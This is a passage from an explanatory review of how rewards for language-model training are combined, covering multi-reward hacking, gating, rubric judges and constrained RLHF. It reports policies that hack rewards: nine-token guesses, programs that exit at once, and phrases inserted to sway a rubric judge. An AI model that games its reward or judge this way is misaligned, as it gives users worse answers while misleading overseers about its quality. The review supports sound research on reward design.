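Two judges disagreed on whether that made the science answers worse. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy in almost every pair it decided, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 90%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave more weight to the extra completeness. The weighted sum also beat ProRubric, by 62.9 to 61.1, on ResearchQA, a benchmark that rewards broad coverage of the scientific literature. The researchers could not explain why appropriateness improved on the writing tasks.

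### When the easier reward takes over

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo et al., 2026) studies a simpler case with two rewards, each 0 or 1. The primary reward, R_P, is for what the developer mainly wants, such as a correct answer, and the auxiliary reward, R_A, is for something secondary, such as a short answer.

In the model, the policy chooses among three strategies, one of which earns nothing. The auxiliary strategy always earns R_A and earns R_P with probability η. The primary strategy earns both rewards with probability η. Otherwise, it earns R_P alone with probability ρ and nothing if it fails. η measures how compatible the two aims are, and ρ measures how reliably the policy succeeds when it pursues the primary reward.

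A rule f for combining the rewards is symmetric if f(1,0) = f(0,1), meaning that it gives the same score for either reward alone. The theorem assumes that f gives a higher score for one success than for none, and at least as high a score for two as for one. If η and ρ are both below 1, the average GRPO update then leads the policy to the auxiliary strategy with a probability approaching 1. This happens even if the policy mostly used the primary strategy at the start.

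The proof compares the two strategies case by case. With probability η both earn the full reward, so neither has an advantage. In the remaining cases the auxiliary strategy always earns the payment for one success, but the primary strategy earns it only with probability ρ. The difference in expected reward is

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\big(f(1,0)-f(0,0)\big)$$

which is positive whenever the primary strategy can fail. An answer's GRPO advantage never falls when its own reward rises, so the auxiliary strategy also has the higher average advantage. The primary strategy may gain ground for a while if it is much more common, but the easier one eventually overtakes it.

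For example, let η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, and let the reward be the average of R_P and R_A.

| Strategy | Correct | Short | Average reward | True value (0.9 correctness, 0.1 brevity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary | 10% | 100% | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| Primary | 91% | 10% | 0.505 | 0.83 |

In this example, a policy that is right 91% of the time scores lower than one that is right 10% of the time, even though neither reward is flawed and the judge makes no mistakes.

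The model's success rates are fixed, but a real policy can get better at solving problems or learn to solve them briefly. Li and colleagues therefore trained language models on hard mathematics problems, with a second reward for answers under 200 tokens. In another setting, the second reward went to any answer with a negative final number, to imitate a faulty checker. Only about 5% of the correct answers are negative. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B. Pass@4 is the share of problems the policy solves at least once in four attempts.

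| Reward | Pass@4 with brevity | Average tokens | Pass@4 with negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 |
| Average of the two | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 |
| 0.9 correctness, 0.1 auxiliary | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 |
| Gated on correctness | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 |

When the reward also favored brevity, the policy stopped reasoning and guessed. A smaller policy trained the same way was asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, and it answered "1" in eight tokens. The correct answer is 4. Similarly, when the second reward was for programs that ran in under 3 milliseconds, the policy mostly wrote programs that exited immediately without solving the problem.

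### Why a small weight may not protect correctness

The obvious precaution is to give the auxiliary reward less weight. In the two-reward model, this would work if the policy followed the exact gradient of its expected reward and the ratio of auxiliary to primary weight was below ρ. Under GRPO, it can fail on hard questions. Suppose all eight answers to a question are wrong and two of them are short. With a brevity weight of 0.1, the short answers earn 0.1 each and the others earn nothing, so each short answer gets an advantage of about +1.7. A weight of 0.001 would produce the same advantage, because GRPO rescales the rewards.

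A small weight therefore matters only in groups that contain at least one correct answer. In the negative-answer setting, a weight of 0.1 protected the 4-billion-parameter policy but not the 1.7-billion-parameter one, whose pass@4 fell to 0.040. The smaller policy failed at every weight Li and colleagues tried, from 0.1 to 0.5, and lower weights only delayed the failure.

### Gating on the primary reward

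Gating gives no credit for the auxiliary reward unless the answer also earns the primary one. Li and colleagues use

$$R=R_P\cdot\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ = 1, a wrong answer earns 0 whether it is short or long, a long correct answer earns 0.5, and a short correct one earns 1. In the model with three strategies, the policy then converges to the primary strategy for any positive λ, as long as that strategy sometimes succeeds.

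Gating kept most of the benefit of both rewards. When the rewards were for correctness and brevity, Qwen3-4B reached 0.581 with gating and 0.220 with the plain average. Its answers with gating were 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. The benefit was smaller on two Llama models, where gating for brevity lowered the share of correct answers from 77% to 66% and 63%.

Someone still has to decide which reward is primary. Li and colleagues automate this choice by briefly training the policy on each reward alone and choosing the reward that moves the policy least from its original behaviour, measured by KL divergence per token. They reason that exploiting a reward usually requires answers the original model would almost never give, such as the same negative number every time. The method chose correctness in all their settings. But a reward that barely changes the policy isn't necessarily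 good, and many rubrics have several primary aims.

A gate is also only as reliable as the judgment behind it. Li and colleagues checked correctness against known answers or by running programs. Lv and colleagues tested a hard gate that relied on a language-model judge, and it did worse than a weighted sum.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, add a gate to a rubric for questions about images. The reward is a weighted sum, but it becomes zero if the answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. To limit judging errors, a program checks extracted values, such as a number or a time, where possible. A policy trained this way averaged 78.2 on 15 benchmarks, up from 73.5, while training on final answers alone gave 77.4. The method changes several things at once, and no experiment isolates the gate's effect.

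### What each rule lets a policy trade

The three ibuprofen answers show how other rules limit compensation. Their scores for correctness, coverage and clarity were 9, 4 and 8 for A, 8, 8 and 5 for B, and 4, 10 and 10 for C, the dangerous one. A weighted geometric mean multiplies the scores, with the weights as exponents:

$$r=\prod_j s_j^{\,w_j}$$

| Rule | A | B | C | What a policy can still trade |
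|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 7.3 | 7.4 | 7.0 | Any attribute for any other, at a fixed rate |
| Weighted geometric mean | 6.89 | 7.28 | 6.32 | Any attribute for any other, but low scores are harder to offset |
| Minimum | 4 | 5 | 4 | Nothing can offset the lowest score |
| Weighted sum if correctness is at least 6, otherwise 0 | 7.3 | 7.4 | 0 | Correctness above 6, and coverage for clarity |

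The geometric mean widens the gap between B and C from 0.4 to about 1 point, but GRPO rescales the gaps, so C's advantage hardly changes (−1.3 instead of −1.4). The geometric mean also still lets high scores make up for a low one. An answer with perfect coverage and clarity needs a correctness score of 4.8 to match B under the weighted sum and 5.3 under the geometric mean. Padding answer A to raise its coverage from 4 to 7 still moves it into first place, with 8.15. The geometric mean strictly limits compensation only when a score is near zero, because that score then pulls down the whole total.

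Taking the minimum prevents a high score on one attribute from making up for a low score on another, but it treats every attribute as equally important. It can't separate A from C, because leaving out background lowers the score as much as endangering the patient. It also removes the incentive to improve anything except the weakest attribute.

In Li and colleagues' experiment with brevity, the minimum failed for a different reason. It gave no credit for solving the problem first and shortening the solution later. A long correct solution earned nothing, while a nine-token guess earned full reward whenever it was right. The policy trained on the minimum gave answers that were both short and correct about 20% of the time, compared with 33% for the gated policy, so better behaviour was possible.

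A correctness threshold removes answer C without penalizing A for being thin. If the judge's correctness scores have a typical random error of 1 point, C reaches the threshold of 6 only about 2% of the time. But if the judge consistently overrated C's correctness by 2 points, C would pass every time, and its total would be 8.0, ahead of both sound answers. A policy can also still raise its total by lowering correctness to 6 if coverage and clarity improve enough. An answer that scores 6 for correctness and 10 for both coverage and clarity also gets 8.0.

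### Log-sigmoid sums

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, developed a softer version of "good in every respect" for Bradley–Terry reward models. They train one model for each property and choose a reference score that counts as good enough. For harmlessness, the reference is the score of a stock refusal. For helpfulness, it is a score that about 15% of the original policy's answers exceed. The combined reward is

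$$u(x,y)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r_i(x,y)-r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Each σ term is the probability that an annotator would prefer the answer to the reference on property i. Adding the logarithms of these terms gives the logarithm of their product. That product is the probability that the annotator would prefer the answer on every property, but only if the judgments are independent once the prompt and answer are fixed. A halo effect would break that assumption.

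Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another has a 45% chance on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Their raw Bradley–Terry scores add up to the same total, because the second answer's high harmlessness score offsets its low helpfulness score. Multiplying the probabilities instead gives 0.81 and 0.45, so the transformed reward favours the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8. The product can't exceed the lowest probability, however high the others are.

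The transformation also reduces the reward for improving an answer that is already good. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, raising an answer's chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% makes the ideal policy about ten times as likely to give that answer with raw scores, but only 1.01 times as likely with transformed ones. Reward models can rarely tell such answers apart reliably, so this removes some of the incentive to exploit their errors. When Wang and colleagues trained a small policy to be both helpful and harmless, the transformed sum did better than the raw sum at every KL penalty strength they tried.

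These benefits depend on graded scores. If each criterion is either met or not met, its transformed score has only two possible values. With two equally weighted criteria and the same transformation for both, the total depends only on how many criteria the answer meets. GRPO removes the difference in scale between this total and a plain sum of the verdicts, so the advantages are identical. Li and colleagues confirmed this in training, where the log-sigmoid sum collapsed in the same way as the plain sum.

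### Constraints on averages

A constraint sets a limit on one quantity while training maximizes another. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues published in 2024, trains one model to score helpfulness, r, and another to score harm as a cost, c. As *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) sets out, the policy maximizes the average of r, minus the usual KL penalty, subject to

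$$\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]\le\tau$$

where τ is the highest average cost allowed. This stops a policy from buying more average harm with extra helpfulness once it reaches the limit. It can still trade harm between answers, because the average covers all prompts. If a developer required an average correctness of 6, a policy could meet the limit by scoring 8 on half its answers and 4 on the rest, so answer C could survive. Later variants tighten the constraint, for example by requiring the average to stay within the limit with high confidence, or by restricting the whole distribution of costs.

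Algorithms usually enforce constraints by turning them back into a sum. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) writes the combined reward as

$$S_\lambda(x,y)=\sum_{k} w_k R_k(x,y)+\sum_{j}\lambda_j R_j(x,y)$$

The first sum contains the ordinary objectives with fixed weights, and the second contains the constrained ones. Each multiplier λ_j rises while the policy violates constraint j and falls, but not below zero, once it complies. At any moment the policy is optimizing a weighted sum, but the developer sets an acceptable level for each constrained objective instead of a fixed weight, and the algorithm searches for weights that achieve those levels.

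Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) used constraints to prevent overoptimization in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version of this method with one reward model. Researchers first train several policies without a KL penalty, compare the proxy reward with the gold score to find where overoptimization begins in each, and keep the most cautious value. They then train the final policy to reach that proxy reward while staying close to the starting policy. The multiplier on the proxy reward can become negative, which penalizes exceeding the target. The method needs a gold score in advance, and the target may not suit a different policy.

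Li and colleagues tested a constrained method, which also collapsed, with a pass@4 of 0.222 in the brevity setting. The method maximized correctness while requiring at least half of the answers to be short. The constraint's multiplier fell to zero within about twenty steps after the policy met this requirement, but training on correctness alone did not bring the reasoning back. But they did not test the reverse, with a minimum level of correctness as the constraint.

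### The cost of strict rules

Strict rules often give every answer to a prompt the same reward, which gives GRPO no training signal. Suppose a policy meets each criterion 70% of the time, independently, and an answer earns reward only if it meets them all. If GRPO samples eight answers per prompt, all eight fail about 23% of the time with five criteria, 80% with ten, and more than 99.9% with 27, which is about the number in the shorter medical rubrics.

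The problem is less severe with real criteria because they are correlated, but it is still large. When ProRubric used a single group, in 63 to 66% of the sampled groups of answers, every answer received the same reward. Appropriateness was as high as with several groups, but coverage was 1.5 points lower, which ProRubric attributes to the weaker signal.

Strict rules also magnify a judge's wrong rejections. If a judge wrongly rejects 5% of the criteria an answer meets, an answer that meets all ten criteria has only a 60% chance of getting credit for all of them.

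Partial credit reduces both problems, and so does using several groups instead of one. Yu and colleagues also stretch scores that are nearly tied. If all the answers in a group are above a set threshold on a criterion, scores of 0.91, 0.95 and 0.99 become 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If every answer is at or below the threshold, no score can rise above 0.5, so the best of several failing answers doesn't get full marks.

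Stretching restores a signal, but it can also cause the gate to remove a high-scoring answer's reward. Suppose an answer has raw scores of 0.95 on two essential criteria. If another answer in the group scores 0.99 on each, stretching makes the first answer only partly satisfactory on both, and two partial results are enough for the gate to reduce its whole reward to zero. The same answer would have kept its reward in a weaker group.

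## Direct comparisons under optimization

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, attributes resistance to reward hacking to "the rubric's decomposed structure itself". To test this, researchers can optimize against both designs and compare the resulting answers. However, a weighted sum over a rubric differs from a Bradley–Terry model in three respects, and most experiments change more than one of them:

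- Stated criteria or none: the reward model works from a written list of what matters, or from standards it absorbed in training.
- Separate or joint scoring: it scores each attribute or criterion by itself, or it judges the answer as a whole.
- Fixed or learned combination: a person sets the weights in advance, or an algorithm fits them to data. Under implicit aggregation, the judge sees a label for each criterion's importance but decides for itself how to combine the criteria.

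The two designs also tend to draw on different sources of knowledge. A prompted judge uses everything a language model has learned, while a Bradley–Terry model has to learn what people prefer from the comparisons it is trained on. One design can therefore beat the other for reasons unrelated to decomposition.

### Prompted attributes against a trained score

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, ran an early comparison. Their compositional preference model prompts a language model to rate an answer from 1 to 10 on 13 features, such as factuality, readability and sufficient detail, with a separate prompt for each. It adds the answer's length as a fourteenth feature, puts all of them on a common scale, and fits the weights λ to human comparisons by logistic regression:

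$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{c=1}^{14} \lambda_c\,\big[r_c(x,y_1) - r_c(x,y_2)\big]\Big)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted sum of features in place of the network's own score. The criteria are stated, each is scored separately, and the weights are learned.

The standard reward model was a fine-tuned Flan-T5, the same 3-billion-parameter language model that rated the features. Both designs learned from the same data, up to 20,000 comparisons each from HH-RLHF (conversations with an assistant) and SHP (questions and replies from Reddit).

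To measure overoptimization, Go and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues. A reward model trained on more data supplied both the training labels and the gold score. Each proxy, compositional or standard, selected the best of n answers, with n up to 256. The gap between proxy and gold score grew more slowly with the compositional model. The researchers also averaged both scores at each n and computed the rank correlation between the averages, which is 1 if the gold score rises whenever the proxy score does. On HH-RLHF, the correlation was 0.93 for the compositional model and 0.67 for the standard one. On SHP, it was 0.93 and 0.06. The gold model was holistic, so the compositional model did not benefit from sharing its design.

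Another language model, Claude 2, then compared the answer selected as the best of 16 with a random one from the same 16. The table shows how often Claude 2 preferred the selected answer.

| Reward model | HH-RLHF | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, Flan-T5 | 0.588 | 0.564 |
| Compositional, Flan-T5 | 0.742 | 0.580 |
| Compositional, GPT-3.5 | 0.810 | 0.672 |
| Standard, trained on more data | 0.829 | 0.619 |

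With Flan-T5, the compositional model had a clear advantage on HH-RLHF, but the difference on SHP, 0.016, was well within the standard errors of about 0.04. Claude was also instructed to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, which closely match four of the compositional model's features.

Separate scoring explains only a small part of the advantage on HH-RLHF. When Go and colleagues used the helpfulness rating alone, the win rate was 0.707, so about three quarters of the improvement over the standard model came from prompting Flan-T5 with one general question instead of fine-tuning it on comparisons. The remaining 0.035 of the improvement is about the size of the standard error. Six features did as well as fourteen, with a win rate of 0.754.

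The researchers suggest that the standard model had too little data. The last row of the table supports this, since a standard model trained on more comparisons beat the Flan-T5 compositional model on both datasets. *Chasing the Tail* (2025), which recommends rubric rewards as a remedy for overoptimization, reports that 5,000 extra comparisons of answers from other models didn't help a Bradley–Terry model guide the policy, but acknowledges that other developers have succeeded with up to 20 million. A rubric can express a general principle without many examples, so its advantage is probably greatest when comparisons are scarce.

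The compositional model was also more consistent. Go and colleagues trained two copies of each design on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons and used one copy to select answers. As n grew, the two compositional models kept giving similar scores, while the two standard models diverged. The compositional model fits only 14 numbers, which limits how much it can overfit. But both copies relied on the same feature ratings, so any mistake Flan-T5 made in rating would affect both.

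### Adding attributes to a holistic model

A developer could also combine the two designs. Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry model on comparisons and a separate attribute model on HelpSteer2's human ratings, then averaged their scores. They optimized a 2-billion-parameter policy against the average, using PPO and best-of-n sampling with up to 405 answers. The prompts came from a different dataset than the reward models' training data. The average produced higher gold scores than ODIN or GRM, a reward model also trained to generate text. But in best-of-n sampling, it did worse than the Bradley–Terry model alone.

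The likely reason is that the attribute model was much less accurate. Suppose both models measure the same quality on the same scale with independent errors, and the error variance is v for the Bradley–Terry model and V for the attribute model. The error of their average then has variance (v + V)/4, which exceeds v when V is more than 3v.

Attribute models are weak partly because good ratings are scarce. HelpSteer2 has about 20,000 rated answers. UltraFeedback has 240,000, but GPT models supplied the ratings. In separate tests, Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on RewardBench, where guessing would score about 50%. The last two columns show the results of training one network on both kinds of score.

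| Base model, comparisons and ratings | Overall score alone | Attributes alone | Overall score, joint training | Attributes, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 and HelpSteer2 | 64.2 | 55.8 | 71.0 | 65.4 |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 and UltraFeedback | 68.2 | 50.6 | 72.8 | 63.6 |
| Mistral 7B, 40,000 and HelpSteer2 | 68.5 | 66.0 | 77.8 | 79.9 |
| Mistral 7B, 400,000 and UltraFeedback | 76.3 | 76.3 | 79.8 | 80.7 |

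Attribute scores trained alone were little better than guessing with the small Gemma model, but they did as well as the overall score with the larger Mistral model and more ratings. The weakness therefore isn't inherent in scoring attributes.

The jointly trained model, SMORM, has one head for the overall score and one for the attributes. Both heads use the same internal activations, and training minimizes the sum of the Bradley–Terry loss and the regression loss on the ratings. Training on the ratings leads the network to represent differences in correctness or clarity that a comparison doesn't record. The more plentiful comparisons help the network tell good answers from bad ones, and the attribute head can use what the network learns from them.

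SMORM produced higher gold scores than all the baselines under both PPO and best-of-n sampling. Its overall score worked about as well alone as when averaged with the attribute scores. Training on attributes therefore helped, but the policy could still optimize a holistic reward. This is stronger evidence for stating criteria in the training data than for scoring them separately afterwards.

The joint model also learned from more labels than either model alone. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the researchers checked whether that explained the gain by deriving the comparisons from the attribute ratings. Joint training still raised the accuracy of the attribute scores from 51.3% to 56.8% with HelpSteer2 and from 50.0% to 56.3% with UltraFeedback.

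Zhang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why the overall score is enough by itself. If r_S is the overall score and r_M the average of the predicted attribute scores, then for every prompt and answer

$$r_M(x,y) \ge c\,r_S(x,y) - \varepsilon$$

with constants c and ε that depend on the model and data. The theorem assumes that:

- the activations are bounded and vary in every direction
- the attributes, taken together, are not negatively correlated with overall preference in the training data
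- both heads have reached their best possible fit

The guarantee may be weak because nothing ensures that ε is small. With c = 0.5 and ε = 3, an overall score of 4 guarantees only that the attribute average is at least −1. The bound also applies to predicted attributes, so it would still hold if both heads overrated the same bad answer.

A second theorem shows that joint training reduces prediction error when data is plentiful. But the theorem assumes that the error is sampling noise and that the model has no lasting bias. A learned preference for long answers is such a bias, so the theorem leaves out a main cause of reward hacking.

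### What a written list adds

Gunjal and colleagues tested the effect of stated criteria more directly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. During training, GPT-4o-mini gave each answer a single rating from 1 to 10. In their best-known comparison, the policy scored 23.9% on HealthBench when the judge rated answers without a rubric and 35.9% when the judge was given a rubric to consider in its rating (implicit aggregation).

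This comparison isn't a fair test of rubrics, because the language model that wrote them was given a reference answer to each question and the judge giving plain ratings was not. Other runs in the same experiment provide better controls.

| Judge's rating based on | No reference answer | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| The answer as a whole | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| A rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

In the upper right run, the judge saw the reference answer, while in the lower right run only the rubric's writer saw it. The rubric added 8.1 points without reference answers and 4.2 with them, so about a third to two thirds of the 12-point difference remains after matching the information. Training the policy to imitate the reference answers gave only 20.4%.

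The rubrics in the table came from o3-mini, a reasoning model, and might have given the judge some of that model's knowledge. But the policy still scored 32.7% when GPT-4o-mini wrote the rubrics without reference answers, and 31.9% with rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. A judge can therefore benefit from criteria that it could have written itself. Since both rewards are single ratings, the comparison is good evidence that stating criteria helps, but it does not test scoring each criterion separately.

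HealthBench also scores answers against physicians' criteria, which favours a policy trained on similar criteria. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the rubric's relative gain over plain ratings was at most 7%. When Gunjal and colleagues varied the judge in another medical experiment, the rubric's advantage ranged from 0.1 points with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge to 4.7 points with a 7-billion-parameter one.

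*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares more kinds of reward on everyday requests. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 instructions and gave each item an importance weight. The same model then scored two answers from a 7-billion-parameter policy on every item, taking the average of 25 ratings from 0 to 100. Where a program could check an item, such as a required keyword, the program's result and the model's score counted equally. The answer with the higher weighted average across items was treated as the better one.

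The researchers then trained the policy on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one without a separate reward model. They repeated the procedure with other sources of preferences, including the same judge without a checklist.

| Source of preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
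| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 82.6 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Skywork, a holistic reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 | 79.4 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 81.2 | 46.4 | 38.1 |
| Judge, one rating | 75.2 | 76.1 | 81.5 | 44.4 | 33.4 |
| Judge, average of four general qualities | 74.6 | 80.0 | 80.8 | 47.9 | 38.7 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 84.4 | 48.4 | 37.1 |

The first three benchmarks measure how well answers meet specific requirements, and only the checklist improved scores on all three. The last two compare whole answers with another model's, adjusting for style or length. Skywork did best on both, so the claim in the paper's title holds for following detailed instructions but not for general quality.

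The checklist beat the single rating from the same judge on every benchmark, but it changed two things at once by adding criteria and scoring them separately. A request to translate a greeting into Spanish suggests how this can help. Without the checklist, the judge gave 100 to both a correct translation and a string of fragments in several languages. With it, the judge gave the correct translation 95.2 and the fragments 0.

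Programs contributed only part of the gain. On a stricter FollowBench measure, where an answer must meet every requirement, the policy scored 75.3 with them, 73.8 without them, and 70.3 after training on single ratings. How the checklists were written mattered more. The main method showed the language model answers of varying quality and asked it to list the ways they could fail. Checklists written from the instruction alone did not improve the starting model's results on IFEval or on the FollowBench measure in the table.

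The reward based on four general qualities also scored each quality separately and combined the scores in a fixed way, but it did worse than the checklist on four of the five benchmarks. Gunjal and colleagues likewise found that four general criteria, such as correctness and conciseness, worked less well than rubrics written for each prompt. Decomposition seems to help mainly when the criteria fit the prompt.

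DPO put little optimization pressure on the checklist, because the policy learned from fixed pairs and could not keep searching for answers that the judge would score too highly. Even so, in early runs the policy sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. The researchers then added a maximum-weight item to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the request directly and leave out unnecessary material. The final comparison therefore used checklists that had already been revised to address this weakness.

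### Scoring criteria together or separately

*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) gives two reasons to score criteria separately. First, errors in the separate scores partly cancel if they are at least partly independent. Second, separate scores distinguish more finely between answers. A rating from 1 to 10 has ten possible values, but ten yes-or-no criteria with different weights can produce up to 1,024 totals. Fewer ties would give GRPO more signal, especially early in training, when most answers are only partly right.

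When researchers have kept the criteria the same, scoring them jointly has done better than taking a weighted sum of separate scores. Gunjal and colleagues report that joint scoring, which they call implicit aggregation, gave the best results overall and that fixed weights can be brittle. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a single holistic score recovered part of the appropriateness lost in training on the weighted sum.

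A judge that gives one rating also decides how the criteria trade off, so these results don't show that judges assess criteria better when they consider them together. The weighted sum may have done worse because it let minor merits offset serious faults. A cleaner test would have the judge score each criterion separately and then decide how to combine those scores into one rating.

Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in their experiment. This may also have put the weighted sum at a disadvantage, since Mahmoud and colleagues found that model easy to exploit.

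Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, obtained the opposite result on creative writing. Their method compares every pair of stories in a group on one criterion at a time. A story's reward on criterion m is the share of the other stories it beats:

$$R^{(m)}_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} y^{(m)}_{i\succ j}$$

where G is the number of stories and y is 1 if the judge prefers story i to story j and 0 otherwise. The judge is a frozen copy of the original 4-billion-parameter policy. Training starts with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest equally.

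On FictionBench, where GPT-5.2 compares stories in pairs, the policy trained on a decomposed reward beat the original model 73.9% of the time, while the policy trained on one score for the whole rubric beat it 57.5% of the time. The difference was much smaller on the LechMazur writing benchmark, where the decomposed-reward policy scored 80.9, the single-score policy 80.3, and the original model 77.0.

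Unlike whole-rubric scoring, the method separates the criteria, uses comparisons instead of absolute scores, and changes the weights during training. Comparisons alone could account for much of the difference on FictionBench. When every story in a group is good, a judge may give them all an 8 but can still pick the better of two. The result shows that scoring criteria separately can work well, but not that it caused the improvement.

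### Fixed and learned combinations

Other experiments keep separate scores and change only how the reward uses them. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a statistical model from educational testing. It treats each criterion as an exam question and estimates the answer's quality, θ, from the pattern of verdicts. In the standard form of such a model, the probability that an answer meets criterion j is

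$$P(c_j = 1 \mid \theta) = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta - b_j)\big)$$

where b_j is the criterion's difficulty and a_j is how sharply it separates better answers from worse ones. The verdicts affect the estimate of θ only through the sum of a_j c_j. The result is therefore still based on a weighted sum, but the weights come from how informative each criterion is instead of how important someone says it is.

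With a 4-billion-parameter policy, this method scored 1.7 points higher than ordinary GRPO, averaged over four sets of tasks. On hard criteria in medicine and science, the gain was 2.8 to 5.6 points. The method treats every criterion as a measure of the same underlying quality. If good and bad answers were equally likely to include an essential safety warning, the criterion requiring it would get almost no weight. A criterion against padding could also lose weight if thorough answers usually did better on the rest of the rubric.

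Fitted weights can also depend heavily on the model that scores the attributes. On the same HH-RLHF data, Go and colleagues' regression gave readability a weight of +0.18 when GPT-3.5 rated the features and −0.12 when Flan-T5 did. The weight for helpfulness was 0.25 with GPT-3.5 and 0.04 with Flan-T5. Most of the features are positively correlated, so the regression can shift weight among them with little effect on its predictions. The shift could matter under optimization because the Flan-T5 version gives a more readable answer a lower reward if its other ratings stay the same.

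In Gunjal and colleagues' tests of implicit aggregation, telling the judge how important each criterion was didn't help, but including the less important criteria did. The policy scored 37.2% on HealthBench with the full rubrics, 38.8% with the same rubrics without labels such as "Essential" and "Optional", and 34.9% with only the essential criteria.

A developer can also avoid choosing a single set of weights by training the policy on one group of criteria at a time, as Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) do in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*. On HealthBench, this did better than fixed weighted sums for policies from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers think this is partly because adding up scores shrinks the differences between answers. That can't be the whole explanation under GRPO, whose rescaling cancels any uniform shrinkage. Alternating also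 prevents gains on one group from making up for losses on another within the same phase of training.

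## Whether fixed criteria are easier to game

If auditors can read a scoring rule, the people it scores usually can too. U.S. News, for instance, publishes its formula for ranking American law schools. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, describe schools that created jobs for their own graduates and cut the number of full-time students to raise their median test scores. Unlike these schools, a policy in training usually can't read the written rubric used to score it, but it can still exploit the criteria.

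### Exploiting an unseen rule

In ordinary rubric training, the judge receives the criteria and the policy receives only the user's question. Suppose one criterion is that the answer should include a reminder to drink water. A few of the policy's answers include one by chance and score slightly higher than the rest of their group. GRPO makes those answers more likely, so more answers contain the reminder in the next round, and the policy learns to meet the criterion from the rewards alone.

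Hiding the standard therefore gives little protection. In the CHERRL experiments, policies discovered most of the planted bonuses through reward alone, and policies trained on Bradley–Terry models exploit standards that nobody has written down. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) cites a case from rubric training in which policies began to insert sentences such as "The following advice is the most relevant", which often convinced the judge.

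Access to the rubric can still make the problem worse, as it did in *OPD Before RL* for policies that first imitated answers written with the rubric visible. A published rubric might also end up in a later model's training data.

To learn a behaviour from reward alone, a policy must be rewarded for it repeatedly. *Rubric Dropout* points out that many rubrics share generic criteria such as "well-organized". If a bulleted summary satisfies that criterion on every prompt, training reinforces the summary at every step. A Bradley–Terry model that stays the same throughout training can reward a behaviour just as consistently. *Chasing the Tail* notes that the standard remedy for such a model is to keep collecting human comparisons and updating it, which is slow and expensive.

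### What economists know about gaming

Economists study a similar problem in how employers pay workers. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides effort among several tasks, or several dimensions of one task, and is paid according to measured performance. If effort on one task makes effort on another harder, higher pay for one draws effort away from the other. The paper illustrates this with the controversy over paying teachers by their students' test scores, since such pay could lead teachers to neglect whatever the tests leave out.

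A worker will put effort into both of two competing tasks only if extra effort earns the same pay on each. An employer who can't measure one of the tasks can't pay for it, so it may be best to weaken the incentives on both. This model can therefore explain fixed wages even in jobs with good measures of output.

Halving every weight in a rubric would not have this effect, because GRPO rescales the rewards. A developer would have to stop training earlier or strengthen the KL penalty, which eliminated most of the gain in coverage in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

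Ederer and colleagues ask whether an employer can do better by keeping the weights uncertain. The idea is old. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates who don't know what an examination will cover have to study everything. In the model, a worker has two tasks and knows which is easier, but the employer doesn't. Effort on the harder task costs λ times as much, and the employer wants effort on both. No set of known linear pay rules can achieve this for both types of worker, those who find task 1 easier and those who find task 2 easier. Instead, the employer announces two rules and lets a coin toss decide which one applies:

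$$w=\alpha+\beta x_1+k\beta x_2 \quad\text{or}\quad w=\alpha+\beta x_2+k\beta x_1$$

Here w is the wage, x₁ and x₂ are measured performance, α is a fixed payment, β is the strength of the incentive, and k, which lies between −1 and 1, is the relative weight of the less rewarded task. A risk-averse worker balances the two tasks as insurance against the coin toss. As long as both tasks get some effort, the difference between them is

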